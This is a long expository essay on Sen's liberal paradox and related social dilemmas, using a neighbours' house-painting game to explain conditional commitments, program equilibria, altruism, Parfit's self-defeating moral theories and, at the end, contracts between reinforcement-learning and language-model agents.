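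The rule that Prude must read the book or pass it on matters because he would otherwise take the only copy and lock it in a drawer. Nobody would then read the book. That outcome is also efficient, because it is Prude's favourite, but it is Lewd's worst and overrides Lewd's right to read.

When each man has his own copy, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither man's best choice depends on what the other has done, so no order of moves helps.

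In the painting game, Alice can make a conditional commitment, which is an irrevocable commitment whose content depends on what others do or commit to. Suppose she will see Bob's house before she paints her own, and she commits to painting hers red if his is yellow and blue otherwise. Bob now scores 2 with yellow and 1 with green, so he paints yellow without having promised to and without anyone having to make him.

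Alice could also promise less. If she binds herself to paint red only with probability $r$ when Bob's house is yellow, he expects $2r$ from painting yellow, so any $r$ above 1/2 persuades him. She then expects $3 - r$. When $r$ is just above 1/2, she expects almost 2.5 and he expects little more than 1. The result is still efficient, but nearly all the gain goes to Alice, who made the commitment.

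If both neighbours make conditional promises about each other's actions, the promises may not determine a single outcome. When each promises to switch colours if the other does, they honour their promises whether both switch or neither does. When Alice promises to do the same as Bob and he promises to do the opposite of her, no pair of colours fits both promises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of \$500 and promise to undercut any competitor by \$50, which would require each price to be \$50 below the other.

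### Predicting the other's rule

In 1971 Nigel Howard avoided such contradictions by arranging commitments in levels, in his theory of "metagames". Suzumura applied this theory to Sen's paradox in 1980, in the paper that also criticised Kelly's waiver rules.

At the lowest level, each neighbour chooses a colour. One level up, Alice chooses a rule that gives her colour for each colour Bob might choose. Her four possible rules are always blue, always red, switch if he switches, and switch if he keeps. At the next level, Bob chooses a plan that gives his colour for each of her four rules, so he has sixteen possible plans. Suzumura calls this complete mutual prediction, because Alice can predict Bob's colour and Bob can predict Alice's rule.

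Red and yellow is now a stable outcome. Suppose Alice's rule is to switch if Bob does, and Bob plans to paint yellow if she has that rule and green otherwise. Neither has a reason to change. If Bob painted green instead, his score would fall from 2 to 1. If Alice changed her rule, he would paint green and she would score at most 1.

But the outcome where Alice paints blue and Bob paints green is stable too. If Bob plans to paint green whatever rule Alice chooses, she can do no better than always painting blue, and green is then his best reply. The two outcomes where one neighbour scores 0 aren't stable, because that neighbour could guarantee 1 by keeping the colour they like.

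Suzumura concludes that mutual prediction can resolve the paradox, since red and yellow is the only outcome that is both stable and efficient. However, he adds the efficiency requirement separately. With prediction alone, neighbours who expect blue and green have no reason to leave that outcome. One attraction of the theory, he points out, is that each neighbour can work out which outcomes would be stable for them using only their own preferences.

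The theory helps less with the conformist and the non-conformist, whose game has the structure of matching pennies. If Bob and Alice each believe they can respond to the other's colour, each expects to win, but no outcome satisfies both. Their beliefs can't both be correct, a point Suzumura makes about such beliefs in general.

He also claims that nothing is stable when the two agree about who responds to whom, but this seems mistaken. If both accept that Alice responds to Bob, she always paints the colour he didn't choose. He can't prevent this and she has no reason to stop, so a mismatch is stable. The harder problem would be getting Bob to accept that she responds to him, because whoever responds wins.

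### Commitments that respond to commitments

Howard's model has infinitely many levels, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity discouraged people from using it. Their own model needs no levels because each commitment responds to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action.

Each player $i$ has a set $D_i$ of commitment devices. A response function $R$ gives a pair of actions for every pair of devices:

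$$R(d_1, d_2) = (s_1, s_2).$$

The players choose their devices at the same time, and the devices determine the players' actions. Since $R$ is defined for every pair of devices, the commitments can't contradict each other. A newspaper that applied this test would refuse the promise to undercut by \$50, because it wouldn't determine a price if both shops made it. The newspaper could accept a promise to match the price printed in the other shop's advertisement.

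A set of devices is voluntary if each player can choose any ordinary action without conditions, and the other player's devices can't react to which ordinary action that player chooses. A player who prefers not to commit can therefore play the original game.

In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can act alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the scores from the painting game, one spouse gets:

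| Own choice | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates alone | Other is aggressive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Be aggressive alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than any other, and is the best choice if the other spouse hires one too. Two flexible lawyers are therefore an equilibrium that gives each spouse 2. (Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, which gives each of them 1.)

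The paper's main theorem is that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary set of devices that supports every individually rational payoff the players could reach by a joint lottery over outcomes. A payoff is individually rational if the player receives at least the minimum to which the other player could hold them. For Alice, this minimum is 1, because she can always reply to green with blue. In the painting game, the theorem covers every pair of payoffs in the area with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

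The players may need a lottery to share the gains fairly. In the custody game, each could secretly write down 1 or 2, having agreed that Alice gets her way if the numbers match and Bob gets his if they differ. If either player picks at random, each expects 2.5 whatever the other writes, so they don't need to trust each other or find a neutral person to toss a coin. Instead of using sealed envelopes, each could publish a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on their choice, and reveal the factors later. Nobody else could factor the number in practice.

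The proof uses the same idea.

1. Each device contains a proposed joint lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action.
2. If the two proposals are the same, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result decides which outcome of the lottery the players carry out.
3. If the proposals differ, each player takes the fall-back action. A player who doesn't want to commit submits a blank proposal, which never matches.

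To reach a particular target, both players propose the lottery that produces it, pick their numbers at random, and choose the fall-back action that holds the other player to their minimum. Alice can't influence the draw, because if Bob's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the result of adding hers. If she makes a different proposal, she faces Bob's fall-back action and gets no more than her minimum.

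Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open where such devices would come from. Their model also counts an ordinary legal contract as a pair of conditional commitments. The theorem assumes that the players can't break their commitments, so enforcement is still needed. If Alice commits herself by instructing a lawyer, for example, somebody or something must stop her from quietly replacing the lawyer.

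Like contracts, conditional commitments can hurt people outside the deal. When all the sellers in a market promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each of them, so the sellers profit while their customers pay more.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program can serve as a commitment device. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the other use their disk space.

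Adapted to the painting game, his program switches colours if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps the current colour. If both neighbours submit it, each scores 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program keeps his house green and she scores at most 1. The program avoids Howard's problem of circular predictions because it compares the two programs' texts instead of predicting what the other program will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces this kind of game back to R. Preston McAfee in 1984.

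The neighbours can submit the same text even though they paint different colours, because the program can check which player it is acting for. Tennenholtz uses this to extend the result to any number of players. His program compares itself with each of the others in turn. If it finds one that differs, it helps hold that player to the minimum. If they are all identical, it carries out the agreed action.

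He proves that the payoffs the players can reach in this way are exactly the individually rational ones that result from independent choices. The restriction to independent choices can be costly. Suppose two players can each fight or give in. Whoever fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give in. A coin toss to decide who gives in is worth 5 to each of them. If each instead fights with probability $p$, independently of the other, each expects

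$$10p(1-p) + 2p^2 = 10p - 8p^2,$$

which is never more than 3.125. Kalai and colleagues make this comparison and explain that Tennenholtz considers only players who settle on one definite program. In their model, players can randomise when they choose their devices, which is how they create a joint lottery.

A more practical weakness is that the programs have to match exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, gives two examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One program might contain an extra space. Or one person might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", while the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These instructions mean the same thing, but both programs defect because their text differs.

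People who can talk beforehand can send each other the program text. This is harder if they write their programs at different times, or if the task is more complicated than a prisoner's dilemma. Looking for looser similarities is risky. In an early tournament, many programs checked their opponents for particular words, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

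### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014), programs cooperate based on mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest one searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

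Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true.
2. The first step follows from how the programs work, so the system can prove it.
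3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

In this form the programs are idealised, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, reports that Andrew Critch proved a version in which the program looks only for proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters. In a note added to their paper in 2021, Barasz and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proved such limited versions of its results, so Critch's proof for the simplest program doesn't establish that the more elaborate ones also work with a length limit. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a program that is hard to interpret.

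*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't rely on proofs. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and takes the same action.

If Alice and Bob both use this program, hers may run his, which may run hers again, and so on. Each run stops the chain with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chain lasts $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or ten if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The last program in the chain cooperates and the earlier ones copy it, so both neighbours always switch colours. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the opponent's previous move.

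The probability $\varepsilon$ has to be small enough that defecting doesn't pay. Suppose Alice uses this program and Bob's program always paints green. Alice's house is then red with probability $\varepsilon$, and Bob expects

$$3\varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

This is less than the 2 he would get by cooperating as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

Programs based on proofs and those based on simulation also cooperate with each other. Suppose Alice's program cooperates if it can prove that Bob's does, and Bob's program simulates hers. If hers cooperates, his does too, because it either copies hers or cooperates anyway. So if it is provable that Bob's program cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that his program cooperates, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld shows that this works for every pairing of four different programs,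 although one of them needs a suitable setting to tolerate the small random element. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

This is good evidence that the newer programs are less fragile, since people can choose quite different methods and still cooperate. It doesn't show how much difference the programs can tolerate in general. Oesterheld says in the interview that "robustness" here is an intuitive idea with no formal definition. For example, it is unclear how severely a robust program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% of the time.

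Simulation is also harder with three or more players. If a program simulates two others whenever it doesn't stop, each run starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so for small $\varepsilon$ the runs multiply. Simulating one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number of runs, but the program may then punish the wrong player. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 must punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects first. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only be retaliating against player 3.

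Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The list determines how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been, and each program simulates the others in those rounds before responding to the whole history. A simulated program always has fewer earlier rounds than the program that runs it, so the process ends. With this list, the programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without a shared list, no program based on simulation can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's fragile programs can.

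### Bad equilibria and races to commit

These results show that agents can reach an efficient outcome with the right commitments, but not that they will choose those commitments. If Bob submits a program that always paints green, Alice can do no better than to submit one that always paints blue, and the neighbours end up with the original inefficient outcome.

With the short list of lawyers, hiring the flexible one was never a mistake, which seemed to solve this problem. That no longer holds if any program is allowed. Bob might submit one that paints yellow only if Alice's program always paints blue. That stubborn program would then score 3 for Alice, while a more cooperative one would score at most 1.

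Kalai and colleagues compare choosing commitments to choosing among the many different contracts in an estate agent's office. A buyer and a seller each sign one, and the sale goes through only if they have signed the same one. They are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but quite likely to if they can talk, even though nothing they say is binding. Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, in *Commitment Design*, a draft marked as preliminary and incomplete. The problem would then fall to whoever designs the protocol instead of the agents.

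Talking is less effective when the agents want different efficient outcomes. Alice can claim most of the gain by promising to paint red only with probability $r$, and Bob can do the same to her. Suppose each must decide, before hearing from the other, whether to make this firm demand or wait. A neighbour who demands switches with probability $r$ if the other agrees to switch for certain, and otherwise keeps. A neighbour who waits accepts any demand that leaves them with more than 1. If both wait, they agree to switch both houses.

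| | Bob demands | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands** | 1, 1 | $3-r,\ 2r$ |
| **Alice waits** | $2r,\ 3-r$ | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria in which one neighbour demands and the other waits, and each neighbour would like to be the one who demands. If nothing distinguishes them, the natural equilibrium is for both to demand with the same probability $p$. Demanding gains $1-r$ against a neighbour who waits and loses $2r-1$ against one who also demands, so

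$$(1-p)(1-r) = p(2r-1), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

| Probability of switching that each offers ($r$) | Payoffs if only one demands | Chance that each demands | Chance that both demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 and 1.8 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 2.25 and 1.5 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 2.49 and 1.02 | 96% | 92% |

The neighbours seldom clash when their demands are modest, but when each tries to take almost everything, they nearly always end up with blue and green, because someone who waits has so little to gain from giving in.

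The neighbours could avoid the clash if one of them committed first and the other found out in time. But then both want to be first, which can lead to a commitment race where each hurries to bind themselves, perhaps before they know enough to choose a sensible commitment. A clause that switches to an equal split when two demands meet would remove the danger, but only if both neighbours include it.

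### Private information

Commitments can help agents who know different things. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own place. They can't talk, and they simultaneously choose where to go. Their best plan is for each to stay home if the treasure is there and otherwise visit the other, which succeeds two times out of three.

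With conditional commitments, the players always succeed. A player who has the treasure at home chooses a stubborn device, which stays there. A player who doesn't chooses a flexible device, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. This works because each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

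These two players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. When interests conflict, conditional commitments achieve less. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) considers people who commit after learning their own private information. They can reach exactly the feasible payoffs that give everyone a reason to be honest and to take part. These same conditions prevent efficient trade in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, so commitments about actions alone don't remove that inefficiency.

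In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let commitments disclose information as well. Suppose again that blue walls are worth 0.5 to Alice and red ones are worth 0.7 to Bob, as when each named a price and they missed a deal. If Bob just proves that his stake is 0.7, Alice can ask for 0.69. He would do better to use a program that reveals his stake only if Alice's program will reveal hers and accept a price halfway between the two. If her program meets both conditions, Bob pays her 0.6 to repaint and each gains 0.1.

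Disclosure doesn't always need such conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite earlier findings that people who can reveal private information unconditionally often do, partly because others may take silence as a bad sign. But their paper also gives examples where conditional disclosure produces an efficient outcome and unconditional disclosure doesn't.

For this to work, the neighbours have to prove their stakes, since each would otherwise gain by misreporting them. A company might be able to open its accounts, but Alice has no obvious way to prove how much she would mind living in a red house.

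## What changes when the agents are altruistic or moral?

Sen's theorem starts from complete and transitive rankings, whatever the reasons behind them, so it doesn't assume that anyone is selfish. Suppose Prude believes the book corrupts its readers, and would rather take that risk himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd believes the book would do anyone good, and Prude most of all. Each man now wishes the other well, but their rankings haven't changed, so the same three steps rule out every outcome.

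The prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on selfishness, because an agent's score can represent a friend's welfare instead of its own comfort. Goodwill helps only if it changes how the agents rank the outcomes so that they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much benevolence do the neighbours need?

Let the scores in the painting table measure how well Alice and Bob each do, leaving aside any concern for the other. Now suppose each adds to their own score a weight $w$ times the other's. Red paint costs Alice 1 point and brings Bob 2, whatever colour he chooses, so she paints red if $2w > 1$. The same goes for Bob and yellow. Both therefore switch colours once

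$$w > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A smaller weight doesn't change the outcome. If $w = 0.4$, the neighbours still paint blue and green, even though each values that combination at only 1.4 and red and yellow at 2.8.

With general stakes, Alice switches if $w\,b_B > a_A$. When $w = 1$, the same condition determines whether her switch would be worth making if they could pay each other. Impartial neighbours therefore choose the colours that maximise their total score, but nobody compensates the one who gives up a preferred colour. In the earlier example where Bob didn't care about Alice's house, he could agree to paint his house yellow in exchange for 3 points and be better off. An impartial Bob paints it yellow without payment and scores 0.

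Alice might also care about Bob's overall satisfaction, including the satisfaction he takes in hers. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the table scores and $w$ is below 1, then

$$U_A = m_A + w\,U_B \quad \text{and} \quad U_B = m_B + w\,U_A, \quad \text{so} \quad U_A = \frac{m_A + w\,m_B}{1 - w^2}.$$

Dividing by $1 - w^2$ doesn't alter the ranking, so the threshold is still 1/2.

If Bob alone is benevolent, he paints yellow whatever Alice does, so a selfish Alice paints blue and gets 3 points. A concern for fairness would protect him better. Suppose Alice paints first, and Bob loses half a point for every point he finishes ahead of her. If she has painted red, green gives him $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ and yellow gives him 2, so he paints yellow. If she has painted blue, he paints green. A selfish Alice therefore paints red, and both score 2. *Distributional preferences, reciprocity-like behavior, and efficiency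 in bilateral exchange* (Benjamin, 2015) finds that preferences with a kink at "fair" divisions, like Bob's, can make the second mover act as if returning a favour and lead to an efficient outcome.

### Benevolence combined with meddling

People can care about each other's welfare and still have views about what the other should do. Dave and Dodds (2012), in *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency*, model both attitudes together, treating benevolence as a concern for other people's utility and nosiness as a ranking of their specific actions. They model a classic social choice problem as a game between such people and characterise when the impossibility persists. They also identify when people who compare their consumption with others' can overcome the resulting externality without a change in policy.

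The painting game shows how the two attitudes can interact. Let both neighbours have the same stakes, $a$ in their own house and $b$ in the other's, and the same weight $w$ between 0 and 1. They both want the double switch if $b > a$, and they carry it out unaided if $wb > a$. The dilemma therefore remains only if

$$a < b < \frac{a}{w},$$

ignoring ties. With $a = 1$ and $w = 0.4$, they get stuck when $b$ is between 1 and 2.5. Stronger meddling removes the problem, because a benevolent neighbour gives way to a wish that strong.

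This assumes that Alice counts all of Bob's satisfaction, including any pleasure he takes in her hated red walls. She might care only that he lives with a colour he likes. His yellow house would still be worth 2 points to her, but she would subtract $w$ because he lost the colour he likes. If Bob felt the same way, each would value red and yellow at 2 and blue and green at $1 + w$. The original dilemma remains if $w$ is below 1. If $w$ is 1 or more, neither prefers the double switch, so blue and green is efficient. Benevolence can therefore lead either to the outcome the meddlers wanted or to acceptance of each other's taste.

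### Gifts that make both worse off

Suppose Alice cares only about Bob's payoff and Bob cares only about hers. Each can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 1. The table lists their own payoffs, Alice's first, without counting their altruism.

| | Bob gives | Bob does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives** | −1, −1 | −2, 1 |
| **Alice does not give** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

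Alice gives because her gift raises Bob's payoff by 1 whatever he does, and Bob gives for the same reason. Each ends at −1. Both altruists would have preferred no gifts, because the other would then have ended at 0. Parfit notes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that pure altruists can face an analogue of the prisoner's dilemma like this one.

A binding contract not to give gifts solves the problem, but ordinary penalties wouldn't enforce it. A fine wouldn't deter Alice, because she gives no weight to her own losses. Having to pay damages to Bob would encourage her to break the contract, since he would then receive both the gift and the damages. The penalty would have to fall on Bob, or someone would have to send the gift back.

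Such extreme altruism is rare. If Alice counts her own payoff fully and Bob's with weight $w$, she gives only if $w > 2$. Nobody who weighs others' payoffs no more heavily than their own would give a gift that takes more from them than it adds to the recipient. Parfit recommends altruism as a remedy for prisoner's dilemmas, but only up to impartial benevolence, which is equal concern for everyone, oneself included.

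Tilley, in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, agrees that altruism in general does not always prevent prisoner's dilemmas, but describes one type, distinct from utilitarianism, that does. Almeida (1999) argues that a group facing a prisoner's dilemma seems irrational if it adopts either egoism or altruism as its governing principle, but that impartially pursuing everyone's utility is not collectively irrational in the familiar cases.

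### Agents with one shared goal

Impartial agents who agree on the scores rank every outcome the same way. Sen's loop can't arise among them, because each person's rights and the group's unanimous preferences never conflict. They also face no temptation that a contract would need to remove.

Altruistic or moral agents can still fail to coordinate. In a variation on one of Parfit's rescue cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners if they all stand on a platform, where their combined weight raises a lift. Each could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all four go elsewhere, they save 40, and none of them can improve on this by going to the platform alone. They need a plan, and each will follow it without a payment or a threat once they expect the others to follow it.

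Parfit therefore calls a shared aim indeterminate in such cases, not self-defeating. If the four save the hundred, each has done the best they could given what the others did. The aim allows the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

Different beliefs can cause more trouble, because agents with the same goal may rank actions differently. Suppose Alice and Bob now want only to raise the total price of their houses. Alice believes that blue paint on her house would add 1 and yellow on Bob's would add 2, while red and green would add nothing. Bob believes that green on his house would add 1 and red on Alice's would add 2, while blue and yellow would add nothing.

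These estimates are the same as the numbers in the painting table. The two choose blue and green, although both expect red and yellow to add more. A contract would let them switch, but switching could work against their goal. If each is right about their own house and wrong about the other's, blue and green adds 2, while red and yellow adds nothing. They should compare their evidence before they sign.

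The University of Hong Kong's course page *The Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins's claim that the dilemma arises even for moral agents who give equal weight to their own and the other's preferences. The claim can't be true if both agents apply equal weights to the same scores, but it can be if they estimate those scores differently.

### When kindness weakens a bargain

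Many bargains depend on a threat, and a kind person may be unwilling to carry it out. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticise the view that altruism always makes groups work better. They argue, in part, that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal.

A small change to the neighbours' contract shows how this can hurt both sides. Bob must first paint his house yellow, and Alice must then paint hers red. If she paints it blue instead, he can claim damages of 2 points from her, but claiming costs him 1.3. A selfish Bob would claim, because he would gain 0.7. Breaking the contract would then leave Alice with 1 point instead of 2, so she keeps it and both score 2.

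Now suppose Alice is still selfish but Bob gives her score a weight of 0.4. If he claimed, her loss of 2 points would count as 0.8 to him, which is more than the 0.7 he would gain, so he wouldn't claim. Alice knows this and would paint blue. Bob expects this, so he compares $0 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ from painting yellow with $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ from painting green. He paints green, she paints blue, and both score 1. Bob cares about Alice too much to carry out his threat, but not enough to paint yellow without a credible threat. He could make the threat credible again by irrevocably handing the claim to a lawyer who doesn't care about Alice.

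Other people can also exploit an altruist's willingness to help. For example, a mother might top up her son's account to 10 whatever he earns. He could take a job that pays 3, but he dislikes the effort as much as losing 1. If he works, he ends up with $10 - 1 = 9$, so he stays at home and she pays the full 10. If she could commit to a fixed gift of 9, he would work and end up with $9 + 3 - 1 = 11$, and both would be better off by 1. This is the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the prospect of help discourages people from helping themselves.

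If the mother can't refuse to top up the account, she might put her savings into something she doesn't want and can't easily sell. Bernheim and Stark observe that altruists may take such undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation.

In other families, the mother does better by acting last. Suppose one of her two selfish sons can spend 1 to bring his brother 3. If she has already fixed her gifts, he keeps his money. If she will pool the sons' money afterwards and split it equally, he helps because he gains 1 by doing so. Economists call this result the rotten kid theorem.

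*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) shows when an altruist can reach her best outcome by moving before or after selfish agents. If she moves first, she can reach it exactly when, at the margin, a selfish agent's action affects only that agent's own payoff. If she moves last, she can reach it exactly when the selfish agents can't manipulate the "price" of their payoffs, roughly what it costs her to make them better off. If she moves last and can't reach it, the outcome is also Pareto-inefficient.

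### Duties to one's own children

Most people put their own children, friends, patients or clients first, and believe that they ought to. Parfit calls this common-sense morality, and argues that it can be self-defeating in the same way as selfishness.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a child, and they can't communicate. Each can save their own child from a harm of 1 or the other's child from a different harm of 2. Saving her own child is better for Alice's child whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. But if both save their own, each child suffers the harm of 2, when each would have suffered only the harm of 1 if both had saved the other's.

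In Parfit's most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive instead of six. The same thing happens in large groups, for example when fishermen who want to feed their families each catch a little more and exhaust the stock.

Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be worse achieved than if nobody had. The parents fit this definition. Morality requires Alice to protect her child and Bob to protect his, but when both successfully follow it, both children are worse protected. Parfit need not assume that parents should care about all children equally, because the result is bad by each parent's own standard.

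He proposes two main changes:

1. When common-sense morality is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would make each person's moral aims better achieved. Alice and Bob should save each other's children.
2. When some people won't cooperate, each person should still contribute if they believe that at least $k$ people will. Here $k$ is the smallest number of contributors whose own children would all do better than if nobody contributed.

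In the earlier example of residents repainting a street, $k$ would be 12. Even then, each contributor's child would do slightly better if that parent alone stopped contributing, so Parfit has to appeal to a duty rather than parental love.

The revision doesn't require complete impartiality. Parfit's argument covers only groups in which every member's aims would be better achieved. Nearly everyone would lose if nobody helped strangers in distress, but a few rich people with bodyguards might not, so the argument may not apply to a group that includes them. Parfit also doesn't want parents to love their children less. Someone with four children in danger may be unable to let one die to save three of a stranger's, and Parfit accepts that love will sometimes lead to such losses.

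The argument depends on whether a moral theory has to succeed when everyone follows it. Parfit thinks a theory of self-interest doesn't have to, because it is about how each person should act individually, while morality is about how we should all act. Adams (1989) summarises Parfit as concluding that self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but only common-sense morality fails in its own terms as a result. Someone who thinks Alice owes the duty of protection to her child, and not to a code for all parents, could regret the result and still deny that she acted wrongly.

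Parfit's best reply is that common-sense morality would support the change if the parents could talk. Each could promise to save the other's child on condition that the other made the same promise. Promising is the best thing Alice can do for her own child, so her duty as a parent requires her to do it. This reply works well when the parents can communicate but is weaker when they can't, because Alice's child would suffer both harms if she saved Bob's child and he saved his own. The second change addresses this danger by requiring her to contribute only if she expects Bob to do so too. The revision removes the temptation, but the parents still face the problem of trust found in the stag hunt.

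### Would moral agents keep their promises?

Trustworthy agents wouldn't need a court to enforce the neighbours' agreement. If Alice would feel worse about breaking her word than about losing 1 point, she keeps it, even when nobody is watching. Trustworthiness would especially help Prude and Lewd, because they wouldn't have to pay for an inspector.

But Alice also has to know whether Bob is trustworthy, and a selfish Bob would happily give his word and break it. Suppose she believes that he will keep his promise with probability $t$. If she gives her word and keeps it, she expects $2t$, while she can get 1 by refusing to make an agreement. If she cares only about the scores before she has promised anything, she agrees only if

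$$t > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A trustworthy person may therefore turn down an agreement with another trustworthy person because neither can recognise the other.

Parfit thinks that trustworthiness alone will seldom produce a unanimous agreement in a large group, because each person would probably do better by staying out. Reluctance to free-ride helps, because people with this motive prefer to do their share, with or without a formal agreement, once they believe that many others will do theirs, but the motive can't create that belief.

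Parfit also considers Kantians, who do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. Two Kantian neighbours would compare both switching colours with both keeping them, and would switch without any promise. A Kantian with a selfish neighbour would also switch, and would score 0.

### Refusing to trade

Moral agents may keep every agreement they make but still refuse to make this one. Alice might value minding her own business, as Sen does, and think it wrong to bargain over Bob's home.

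If this objection lowers her payoff by $c$ points, she signs only if $2 - c > 1$, and a payment may persuade her when $c$ is larger. If she regards such bargains as forbidden, no payment will persuade her, and offering one may strengthen her objection. Whether blue and green is then inefficient depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe only the colours, both neighbours still prefer red and yellow. If we include how the colours came about, "red and yellow through a bargain" is a different outcome, which Alice likes less than blue and green.

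She can object to bargaining and still paint her house red as a favour. If both neighbours give each other's scores a weight above 1/2, they can reach the red and yellow outcome without a trade.

Some people refuse to trade because they are acting for someone else. In what Parfit calls the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, two lawyers choose on behalf of two prisoners, and each puts their own client first. As a result, both clients confess and spend ten years in prison instead of two. Loyalty is a good reason for each lawyer not to sacrifice their client for the other's, but it is a poor reason to reject a binding agreement that would spare each client eight years.

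## What changes when the agents are artificial?

Software agents, like the prisoners' lawyers, often act for a person or firm, called the principal. Such an agent may be a program that learned by trial and error, or a language model, a system trained on text that can follow written instructions. Sen's theorem applies to any agents with complete and transitive rankings, so the conflict remains when machines replace Alice and Bob. But several assumptions behind the remedies change.

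An artificial agent gets its goals from training or instructions. Sen's theorem is about a rule that has to work for every combination of rankings, but a designer can choose goals that avoid the combinations that cause problems. A company that builds both agents could give them a single shared goal, or make one of them indifferent to what happens in the other's domain. This freedom largely disappears when the agents represent different people. If Alice's agent represents her faithfully, it prefers that Bob's house be yellow as strongly as she does.

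A computer system can also log what the agents do. This makes breaches easier to detect, so smaller fines are enough to deter them. But an artificial agent usually has no money of its own, so the fine must either fall on its principal or reduce something the agent's training or instructions make it pursue.

If the agents' code is readable, they can use the conditional programs described earlier. Each agent also acts for a principal, who can change its instructions before it meets the other agent.

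### Contracts that change the rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Programs that learn together, each from its own reward, tend to learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed adding a contract to the learning environment.

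They start with a game that lasts for many steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agents choose a combination of actions $a$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $R_i(s,a)$. A contract $\theta$ specifies a transfer $\theta_i(s,a)$ to each agent, which is negative if the agent has to pay. The transfers always add up to zero. Play then goes as follows:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a permitted set.
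2. The other agents accept or reject it.
3. If all of them accept, agent $i$'s reward becomes $R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$ at every step. If any agent rejects it, the rewards stay as they were.
4. The agents play the game and remain free to choose any action.

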